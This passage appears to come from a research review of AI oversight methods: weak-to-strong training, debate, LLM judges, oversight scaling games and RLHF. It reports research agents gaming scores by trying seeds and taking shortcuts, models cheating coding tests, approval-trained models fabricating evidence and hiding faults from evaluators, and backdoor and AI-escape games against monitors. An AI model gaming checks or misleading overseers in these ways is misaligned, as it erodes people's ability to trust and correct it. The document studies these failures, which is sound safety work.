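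The favourable results on language tasks may also overstate how well models will learn from human teachers. A student gains nothing by simply copying its teacher's mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of the mistakes made by the small models that taught them. But Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may find people's mistakes easier to copy. Their initial experiments suggest that students generalise better when the teacher's errors are harder to imitate. If so, the systematic human errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about would be the worst kind.

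### Do automatically discovered methods carry over?

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which had to invent training methods that would raise the PGR. The teacher and student were small open models from the Qwen family. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

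The agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this, for instance by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. So 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is, and results on data the agents had not worked on are more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and code, where the task was to judge whether a solution is correct. They could retune settings but not change the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human-tuned baseline for code. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

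The method that did better on chat therefore also did better on mathematics and code. But the second method went from a large gain to a loss. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on the strong model's answers before any training, which are much weaker on code than on mathematics. The company could use that explanation to choose a method for summaries only if it knew how good the strong model's verdicts on summaries were before training.

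The researchers tried one method on a real product, Claude Sonnet 4, with a different set of chat preferences and Anthropic's own training system, but it gained half a point, which is within the range of chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues call it one of the top performers and point to an example with a PGR of 0.78. They suspect they drew out the larger model's knowledge poorly because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two responses. It is hard to conclude more from one attempt with one method. The original experiment and the product test used the same kind of chat comparison, though, so this was a smaller step than going from code to summaries.

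Wen and colleagues had the agents develop their methods on preferences, then tried those methods on checkable work, the reverse of the order used with a canary set. They chose this order because the agents kept finding ways to cheat on the checkable tasks. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs.

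Running programs is a sensible way to find faulty ones, but it is useless for learning how to supervise work that nobody can run. A company that develops an oversight method on programs therefore has to make sure that the method's accuracy doesn't depend on running them. Testing the method on harder programs won't reveal this dependence, because an agent can run those too. Wen and colleagues report that shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on their separate test sets of unfamiliar problems. They recommend developing methods on several domains and testing them on entirely new datasets.

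### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a less capable judge to supervise more capable AI systems. Two models argue for opposing answers, and the judge decides between them. They hoped an honest debater would have the advantage because it could point out the flaws in its opponent's case.

Early tests with language models relied mostly on a single reading-comprehension task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) expanded the testing to nine tasks with 128 questions each. Each question had two possible answers, and the judges were language models no stronger than the debaters. In three tasks, the questions were about an article that only the debaters could see. They could show the judge passages from it, and a tool confirmed that the passages were genuine. The other six tasks covered general knowledge,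 mathematics and coding, logic, science, common misconceptions, and questions with images. In these, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was often less capable.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help, and consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assigned the consultant its answer, which was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

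Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is probably a weak comparison, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat direct answering on the reading tasks when the judge had not seen the article, but it did not beat direct answering by a judge who had. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over direct answering, even when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters.

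If the company tested debate on mathematics and code, it would probably conclude that debate isn't worth the trouble, but it would conclude the opposite from questions about a document the judge can't see. The company's grader can usually read the paper behind a summary, so it is more like the judge who has the article. Debate might still help with a long technical paper if the grader can read every page and miss the passage that contradicts the summary, because debaters could find that passage. None of the nine tasks tests this directly.

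Kenton and colleagues also ran versions in which the AI chose which answer to defend, as a real assistant would. They compare the consultancy version, which uses a single AI consultant, to the conversations in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. In that version, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In debate, the judge did slightly worse than in consultancy when the AI chose the right answer and much better when it chose the wrong one.

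As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A judge listening to a consultant accepts 85% of the answers, right or wrong, while a judge listening to a debate accepts 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The first judge makes 290 mistakes and the second 280, so their accuracy is nearly the same, but the first approves 170 wrong answers and the second 120. A canary score that measures only accuracy would miss most of the benefit of debate.

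These results come from models with no special training as debaters or judges. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than judge arguments, which would put debate at a disadvantage. If they are right, debate's rank against direct answering could change after such training, on some tasks more than others.

### Four games with four different curves

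Overseers and the systems they oversee will both improve, so the company also needs to know which will improve faster. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this in four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They had language models of varying ability play both roles and gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. The difference between two players' Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, predicts how often each will win. The researchers plotted these ratings against the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena.

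In the debate game, the overseer is the judge. Mafia is a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In the backdoor game, the opponent hides a malicious function in a program and the overseer inspects the code. The wargame is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it, while a third model narrates. Engels and colleagues used the fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system's general rating were 400 points above the first overseer's. The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Nested oversight succeeds only if every step does.

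| Game | Overseer's rating as models improve | Opponent's rating as models improve | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises, faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The curves differ between games, so monitoring one game can mislead a company about oversight in another. Suppose an overseer and its opponent start with equal ratings, so each wins half the time, and both then gain 200 points of general ability. In a game where the overseer gains 0.2 rating points for each general point and the opponent gains 1, the opponent ends up 160 points ahead and the overseer wins only 28% of the time. In a game where the overseer gains 0.8 and the opponent gains 0, the overseer wins 72%. A company monitoring only the first game would see a serious decline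 while oversight in the second was improving, and a company monitoring only the second would get no warning about the first.

On code, the opponent's rating mostly reflects programming skill. To win, the opponent has to write a backdoor that works, leaves the program's ordinary tests passing, and escapes the overseer's detection. Better models succeeded more often at the first two. When Engels and colleagues looked only at working backdoors, those from better models were no more likely to escape detection. So the overseer could win less often on code without getting worse at detecting backdoors.

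Results varied even for one method on one type of question. In debates on three sets of questions, judges with higher general ratings did better. On a fourth, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short articles, the performance of judges and debaters mostly did not change with their general ratings. Engels and colleagues conclude that oversight in practice may follow a wide range of patterns. They acknowledge that the general ratings, which come from users' votes, are an imperfect measure of ability.

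### Creative writing and the value of reasoning

Asking an evaluator to write out its reasoning is an oversight method that is easy to apply, and it usually helps on mathematics. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tried it on fiction. The paper collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and counted the story with clearly more upvotes as the better one. It required the winner to be the more recent story, so that it hadn't had longer to collect votes, and balanced the pairs for length.

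Reward models trained on about 44,000 of these pairs chose the more popular story 78% of the time on a separate test set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested as a judge, scored 73%. Reward models trained to write an explanation before the verdict, using explanations generated by GPT-4.1, scored only 72%, and larger versions of them reached 74%. With 2,480 test pairs, each score has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points from chance alone, so the drop from 78% to 72% is well outside chance variation.

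It is less clear that reasoning itself caused the worse results on stories. GPT-4.1 picks the more popular story only 70% of the time when it acts as judge, so its explanations may have taught the reward models some of its own mistakes. But another comparison in the same benchmark also suggests that reasoning adds little here. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 71%, and DeepSeek-V3, which does not, scored 70%. Either way, a developer who chose between the two training methods by their results on mathematics would probably have picked the worse one for stories.

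Success on these stories didn't extend to other writing. On five further benchmarks, which mostly compare edited drafts of AI-generated text, the team's best reward model scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four. In another test, the model picked the best and worst of 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowd workers agreed with its choice 56% of the time. Jokes and surprise endings may count for more in upvotes than in the other benchmarks, so part of this gap could come from different standards for good writing.

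### Leike on hard fuzzy tasks

In January 2026, Leike reported a similar difficulty at Anthropic. His team had spent much of 2025 trying to make oversight methods work on hard fuzzy tasks, with little progress. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says they don't really know why. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that work by improving reasoning wouldn't help. The *LitBench* results fit this guess, though stories and upvotes may be very different from whatever tasks his team used.

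If Leike is right, the labelled tasks may be misleading proxies for the tasks that matter. Checking whether a research summary follows from its evidence surely takes reasoning, so an oversight method could fail on stories and chat preferences but still work on summaries, and the company would have wrongly abandoned it. The company could also wrongly keep a method that improves reasoning on programs but does nothing for the part of a summary that depends on judgement.

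Leike doesn't think this blocks automated alignment research, because he considers much of that research measurable. Developers can use PGR to score work on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation, and automated audits to score work on the behaviour of released models. They can score work on controlling untrustworthy models by having other AI systems attack the controls. Elsewhere, he suggests writing a detailed scoring guide and refining it until it is hard to game. He accepts that research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, may remain hard to evaluate. But his team spends only a small part of its time on work that needs taste, and AI agents could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

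Some later evidence supports him. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in open-ended audits, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. This transfer was better than what Wen and colleagues found on code and in production, but it was shown only for failures that already had usable benchmarks.

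PGR has a more basic limit as a measure of oversight research, because calculating it requires correct labels. A high PGR on labelled tasks shows that a method works on those tasks, but it can be a very poor predictor of the method's effect on another task, as Wen and colleagues' second method shows. Bowkis and colleagues add that tasks which look crisp contain many small judgement calls. Someone running automated attacks on a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did. A reader commenting on Leike's post similarly argued that such judgements occur throughout the research process and can't be picked out and checked separately. They may take up little of a researcher's time, as Leike says of taste, but a poor choice of which behaviours to test can leave a dangerous one unexamined.

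## Work covered by both an automatic check and expert judgement

The company counts a program grade as right when it matches the test results. A programmer maintaining the program would also care whether other people could read it and whether it handled cases that the tests leave out. If the grader's 90% accuracy mostly reflects skill at predicting test results, it may be a poor guide even to how well the grader judges programs. A few studies apply both an automatic check and an expert's judgement to the same kind of work, sometimes to the same items, so they show how far the two can differ within one subject.

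### Right answers and sound proofs

Developers often use mathematics as a checkable task because its problems usually have definite answers, but a mathematician reading a solution also wants to know whether the argument holds. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) built IneqMath, a benchmark of inequality problems that scores the answer and the argument separately. No program can reliably mark a proof written in ordinary language, so the team turned each proof into a question with a short answer. For example, the task of proving that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b becomes finding the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds. Setting a and b to 1 shows that C can't be more than 2, so a model can guess the right answer without showing that 2 works for every other pair.

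Sheng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check whether a model's final answer matched the correct one, since the same number can be written in different forms, such as √2/2 and 1/√2. It made no mistakes on solutions that people had labelled. They also asked a single general-purpose model to judge both the answer and the reasoning in whole solutions. On 80 solutions, its verdicts agreed poorly with human marks. Perfect accuracy at checking answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell a sound argument from an unsound one, even on the same problems.

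The team did much better by splitting the judgement of the reasoning into four narrower questions and putting each to a separate LLM judge:

| Judge | What it looks for | Accuracy against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the answer equals the correct one | 100% |
| Toy case | A general claim that rests on a few examples | 91% |
| Logical gap | A skipped or unsupported step | 96% |
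| Approximation | A rounded number where the proof needs an exact one | 96% |
| Computation | Arithmetic errors, found by rerunning the sums as Python code | 71% |

A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five judges. If the judges' errors were independent, all five would be right about the same solution only about 60% of the time. The overall verdict is probably more accurate than that, because one judge's mistake doesn't change it if another judge rightly rejects the solution. The result supports Bowkis and colleagues' suggestion to split a hard judgement into easier ones. But Sheng and colleagues chose the four questions to catch flaws they had often seen in pilot studies, and a proof that fails in some other way might pass every judge.

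They then tested 29 models on 200 new problems. The average model gave the right answer 43% of the time and produced a solution that passed all five judges 5% of the time. If the judges were correct, about 88% of the solutions with right answers contained at least one flaw. A developer who rewarded right answers would also reward those solutions.

The two scores also rank the models differently. Grok 3 mini had the most correct answers (71.5%), but only 6% of its solutions passed every judge. OpenAI's o3 answered 37% correctly, and 21% of its solutions passed, the highest share of any model. That ranking is rough because Sheng and colleagues limited each reasoning model to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by default, which probably cut some solutions short. With a higher limit, o3's pass rate levelled off at about 31%.

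### The same problems with different wrong answers

A reward model's accuracy on mathematics also depends on which solutions it has to choose between. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AceMath*, compared reward models on two tests that use the same 500 competition problems. In the mathematics part of the original RewardBench, the evaluator chooses between a correct solution that a person wrote and an incorrect one that GPT-4 wrote. In RewardMATH, it has to find the one correct solution among ten. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solution, and language models produced the nine wrong ones. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

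| Evaluator | RewardBench (guessing earns 50) | RewardMATH (guessing earns 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 22.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5 | 51.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 68.9 |

Part of the fall comes from the longer list of candidates. A reward model that ranked the correct solution above any one wrong solution 95% of the time would rank it above all nine 63% of the time, if the nine comparisons were independent. Under the same assumption, ArmoRM's 98.7% would fall to about 89%, so the longer list explains little of its actual fall to 20.5%.

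Liu and colleagues point to style as a partial explanation. Human-written solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed than those of language models, so a reward model could do well on RewardBench by preferring the solution that looks human-written, without checking the mathematics. RewardMATH removes that clue because a model wrote or rewrote every candidate. On a third test, where reward models chose among eight model-written solutions to each problem, four general reward models ranked highly on RewardBench did worse than a majority vote.

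Scores on the two tests are only weakly related. The correlation is about 0.3 across all eleven evaluators that Liu and colleagues list, and about −0.2 among the nine trained reward models. Eleven evaluators are too few for a precise estimate, but someone choosing by RewardBench would have picked ArmoRM, one of the worst at the harder test.

The company could make the same mistake with its canary set. If programmers wrote the correct programs and an AI system wrote the faulty ones, a grader could score 90% by recognising who wrote each program. That skill would not help it judge research summaries, because the same AI system writes both the sound and the misleading ones. To avoid this, the company could take both the correct and the faulty programs from the system whose work the grader will judge, as Frick and colleagues did in their benchmark.

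### Judging with the answer in hand

Whether the judge sees a reference answer also matters. A judge given the question, the response and the correct answer only has to decide whether the response agrees with that answer, while a judge without it has to work out for itself whether the response is right. Accepting 1/√2 when the reference answer is √2/2 takes a little algebra, but not the ability to solve the original problem.

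Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, argue that judging a response is typically easier with a reference answer, and that judging without one is as hard as finding the response's first mistake. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the difference with *VerifyBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 short-answer reasoning questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response that people have checked. Meta's Llama 4 Scout judged 90% of the responses correctly with the reference answer and 74% without it. Guessing would score 50%, so the model's lead over guessing fell from 40 points to 24.

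This is a cleaner test than the one on VersaPRM's labeller, which removed the labeller's written definitions as well as the correct answers. The drop will vary between judges and should be smaller for one that can solve the problems itself. If the company's canary set supplies a reference solution for each program, the grader had that help when it scored 90%. No such solution exists for a research summary, so the company should score the grader on programs without giving it the solutions.

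Reference answers can extend checking beyond mathematics. Su and colleagues took college exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics, removed the multiple-choice options, and kept the expert's answer as the reference. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then judged whether responses matched it. Cohen's kappa between the two models was above 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But kappa would also be high if both models made the same mistakes. Each judge was also given only the last line of a response, so a medical answer that reached the right diagnosis by bad reasoning would pass.

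Judges that usually agree can still be wrong where they disagree. Yan and colleagues built a harder set of 1,000 responses from cases where five strong models had split three to two, and had people decide which responses were correct. People judged 291 correct, so a judge that rejected every response would have scored 70.9%. GPT-4o, which was not one of the five, did best, at 72.6% even with the reference answer. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models are more likely to accept incorrect answers, which would be false approvals in training. They also excluded proofs and open-ended questions from both sets, so even the harder one leaves out the work that the company most needs to judge.

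### A legal exam marked twice

Having the right answer did not help GPT-4o much when it marked long legal arguments in a Polish study. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the exam for lawyers who want to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models sat it after the real candidates had finished, under the same time limits. They took a knowledge test of 50 multiple-choice questions and then wrote a ruling on a case. The official jury and GPT-4o each marked the rulings out of 100, and GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

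| Model | Knowledge test | Ruling, marked by the jury | Ruling, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 11B, a Polish model | 70% | 8 | 85 |

Claude's 40% is misleading, because service limits let it answer only 30 of the 50 questions in time, and it got 20 of those right. A ruling needs at least 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. The jury failed all three rulings by that standard, but they would have passed on GPT-4o's marks.

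The jury and GPT-4o differed most on the use of law, worth 30 points, where the jury gave every model zero and GPT-4o gave every model 28. The jury criticized the models for citing provisions that don't exist or don't apply, and accused GPT-4.1 of inventing a legal problem. GPT-4o's feedback mostly concerned surface features. On language, worth 10 points, GPT-4o gave each model 8, while the jury gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 7 and Bielik 3.

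GPT-4o also missed the differences between the rulings. Its marks span 5 points, while the jury's span 29, and unlike the jury it put Claude above GPT-4.1. Subtracting a fixed number of points from GPT-4o's marks would not correct them, because it got the ranking wrong as well as the level.

The study covers only three rulings on one case, and its LLM judge dates from 2024. A stronger judge might have noticed the citations to provisions that don't exist. The jury may have known that AI systems wrote the rulings and marked them more harshly for it. That could explain some of the 51-point gap between GPT-4.1's two marks, but harsher marking doesn't explain the nonexistent provisions. Karp and colleagues report that the rulings at first seemed valid even to the jury, which found the faults only on closer reading.

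The models did much better on the parts of the job that were easier to check. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 extracted facts such as filing dates, fees and deadlines with about 98% accuracy. Bielik came within 4 points of GPT-4.1 on the knowledge test but was 29 points behind it on the ruling. These scores are for writing rulings rather than judging them, but the company's grader could have the same weakness. It could check perfectly that the percentages in a summary match those in the paper, which is like extracting a filing date, and still approve a summary that draws the wrong conclusion.

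### Programs that pass their tests

Tests can also pass a program that its maintainers wouldn't accept. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared the two standards in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but reviewers found none of it ready to add to the project as it stood. Common faults included missing tests, poor formatting and code that was hard to maintain.

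The sequel, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked maintainers to review AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that takes its problems from real software projects and marks solutions by running tests. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that passed, after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Human programmers can usually revise their code after a review, but the agents could not, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what the agents could eventually produce.

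Suppose that 500 of the company's 1,000 programs pass their tests, and that maintainers would accept 250 of those and none of the others. A grader that predicted every test result correctly would score 100% on the canary set, but it would agree with the maintainers on only 750 programs and would wrongly approve the other 250. The company could not discover this by adding more programs of the same kind, because their tests would also pass programs that maintainers would reject.

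Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The sample was not random, so the share among the other problems may be lower. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

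Faulty tests affect a grader's score differently from missing ones. If 500 of the 1,000 programs are correct and the tests wrongly reject 50 of them, a grader that makes no mistakes scores 95%. A grader that has learned to reproduce the tests' mistakes scores higher, so the company would choose the worse grader.

Automatic checks on mathematics have similar problems. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematics questions in their exam data had a single numerical answer that simple rules could verify, and the share across other subjects was 45.4%. Yan and colleagues tested math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, against human labels. It judged 84% of numerical answers and 72% of algebraic expressions correctly, while GPT-4o mini, given the reference answer, judged 96% and 90% correctly. Scoring GPT-4o mini's judgements against math-verify's would therefore have counted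 many of the program's errors as the model's.

### Judgement inside checkable work

Much of the work in research can be checked. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. This is weak evidence about how often such rejections would happen, because there were only two cases and the judges had already answered the questions their own way. But in these cases, the agents' ability to run the experiments was not enough to produce research that the original authors would accept.

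Such failures would be hard to catch if all checkable work involves small judgements throughout, as a reply to Leike's January post argued. An agent writing a new codebase decides how to structure it so that others can follow it, which results to plot, and which patterns are interesting enough to report. An error in one of these choices can change the conclusion without failing any test, and an overseer can't recheck them all.

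The reply extends the argument in two ways. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the same mistake could appear everywhere and no independent group would be there to notice it. Errors of judgement may also become more common. Models now learn what good technical judgement looks like from the explanations people write to accompany proofs and code. As models move beyond what people can do, such examples will run out, and training will depend more on people's preferences, which are a less reliable signal.

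So the company can infer little about the rest of a project from a grade on its checkable part. A grader could confirm that every program in a research project runs and every number in the report matches the output, and still miss that the agent plotted the wrong comparison. The argument is strongest for errors that leave no later trace. Some errors of judgement surface later, for instance when another team can't build on a result. Using models from several developers would also restore some of the missing independence. But neither would help quickly enough if a developer had to decide about a release within weeks.

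### Fixes tuned on benchmarks

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents tuned fixes for ten known failures against benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the fixes for almost every failure also worked in audits, which try to draw out the same failures in new conversations. This held in conversations of one, three and five turns, and the audit score improved as the benchmark score rose. If this work depended too much on judgement for benchmarks to guide it, the gains should have vanished in the new conversations.

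The design probably helped. Each method had to improve on three to five benchmarks, and its score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a gain on one could not make up for a lack of improvement on another. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also used a benchmark the agents never saw to choose among the leading methods, and saved the audit for the final test. The company could copy this by building its canary set from several kinds of checkable work, provided it has some independent way to tell whether the combined score is a better guide.

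Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than a human expert, graded the audit. It also invented the scenarios and carried on the conversations, then scored the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10. A model's judgement therefore replaces the expert judgement that a benchmark is supposed to predict. A language model also graded the answers on some benchmarks. If a trained model had learned to sound more candid without being more honest, the LLM judges on both the benchmarks and the audit might have rewarded it. This is less likely to explain all the gains because other benchmarks used rule-based scoring and the auditor created new scenarios.

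In a variation on the experiment, Chen and colleagues ran additional agents that could submit only methods an LLM judge considered new. These methods matched or beat the earlier ones on the benchmarks. In the audit, the new method for power seeking did much better than the earlier one, but the new method for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, did worse. Methods with higher benchmark scores usually did better in the audit, but not always.

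The study also used an automatic check to reject any method that clearly lowered the models' scores on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. Scores for following instructions still fell with the best method on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error of the 200-prompt test, so the method passed. Chen and colleagues say that passing the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

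The benchmarks also depended on human judgement. Before the agents began, Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that others had already studied, read about 25 examples and 25 responses from each candidate benchmark, and rejected the benchmarks that failed their criteria. They accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The audit's reliability is easier to test, because people could score a random sample of the conversations without seeing Claude Sonnet 4.6's marks.

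## Overseers facing a model trained to win their approval

Most of the overseers described so far judged work from models that had not been trained to win their approval. But developers also use an overseer's scores as the reward in training, and the model then learns to produce work that the overseer scores highly. This affects programs and summaries differently, because developers can reward a program for passing its tests but can reward a summary only on the overseer's verdict.

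### Two sources of reward

Suppose the grader approves every flawed answer that has a certain feature, such as a careful-sounding note about the work's limitations, and 8.2% of other flawed answers. In March, 2% of flawed programs and 2% of flawed summaries have this feature. Out of 1,000 flawed answers of either kind, the grader approves all 20 that have it and about 80 of the other 980, so its false approval rate is 10%.

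The company then trains the system, rewarding programs by their test results and summaries by the grader's verdicts. A flawed summary with the feature is approved about 12 times as often as one without it, so training makes the feature more common. By June it appears in 60% of flawed summaries. Of 1,000 flawed summaries, the grader approves all 600 with the feature and about 33 of the 400 without it, which raises its false approval rate to 63%. A flawed program with the feature still fails its tests and earns no reward, so the feature stays at 2% among flawed programs and the false approval rate for programs stays at 10%. Because the grader has not changed, the canary score stays the same, and the alarm from the earlier example would trip only by chance.

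Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar in AI-generated research. Training on human feedback favors work that looks correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

The example assumes that tests are a sound reward, which isn't always true. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. Training on tests can therefore teach a model to exploit the tests' blind spots, but it gives the model no particular reason to exploit the grader's. The example also assumes that habits learned on summaries don't spread to programs. If the system started adding the same notes to its programs, the canary score would fall and set off the alarm.

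In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, which were kept for scoring, and train on the answers it approved. Training raised the judge's approval rate from 72% to 94%, but the share of answers that were correct stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge approved rose from 65% to 91%. In a control, Zhou used the same data and training method but rewarded answers for matching the correct one. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true accuracy hardly changed.

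That is good evidence for the mechanism, though the conditions favored a large effect. Zhou made the model answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, so it was usually wrong. When the model could reason at length, it got 84% of a related set of problems right, and the judge overstated its accuracy by only about 9 points. The judge can't approve more wrong answers than the system produces, so the overstatement is largest on work the system does badly. With a different model, Gemma 3 12B, the approval rate rose in only three of five training runs.

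Zhou reduced false approval to 1.2% by requiring the judge to write down its own answer before assessing the one it was shown, compared with 72% when the judge was only told to recompute the answer. This works for mathematics because the two answers either match or don't, but a research summary has no single answer to match. A company that adopted the fix could therefore improve its grader's canary score without making its summary grades any harder to exploit.

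### People's judgement before and after training

People are also easier to mislead after a model has trained for their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program for an algorithm problem. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

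For reading, the team trained against two reward models in separate experiments. One imitated people's verdicts on the same kind of question, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. It had noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so it rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

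Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but the evaluators approved more answers and made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
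| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The team calculated false approval only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on reading answers and spent slightly longer on programs after the model's training than before.

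The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers than the untrained one, which sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. For one problem, its faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, and the evaluator could easily find its error.

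The programming results alone would have roughly predicted the change in false approval on reading. It rose by 18 percentage points on programs and by about 24 on reading with either reward. The relative increases were even closer, at 62% for programs and 59% and 50% for reading with the two rewards. The programming results would not have predicted the level of false approval on reading well, because after training evaluators approved 48% of the faulty programs but 65% to 70% of the wrong reading answers.

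However, the prediction works here because the programming reward imitated how people check programs, whereas a company would normally use the full set of tests. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded both models for true correctness instead, correctness improved and false approval rose much less. The evaluators' confidence in their verdicts on programs also matched their accuracy more closely. A company that trained on full tests for programs and on human approval for reading would probably have seen false approval change little on programs but rise by more than 20 points on reading. This is an inference from separate experiments, since the team trained a different model for each task.

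The models are also small by current standards, and evaluators had only three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. With more time, they would probably have caught more of the errors, though training might still have affected their judgments.

The team also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, and this kind of detector identified those programs almost perfectly. The detector did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. If a company validates its warning system on planted flaws, as Leike proposed for overseers, the system could likewise miss flaws that arise from training.

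### Whether explanations help people find errors

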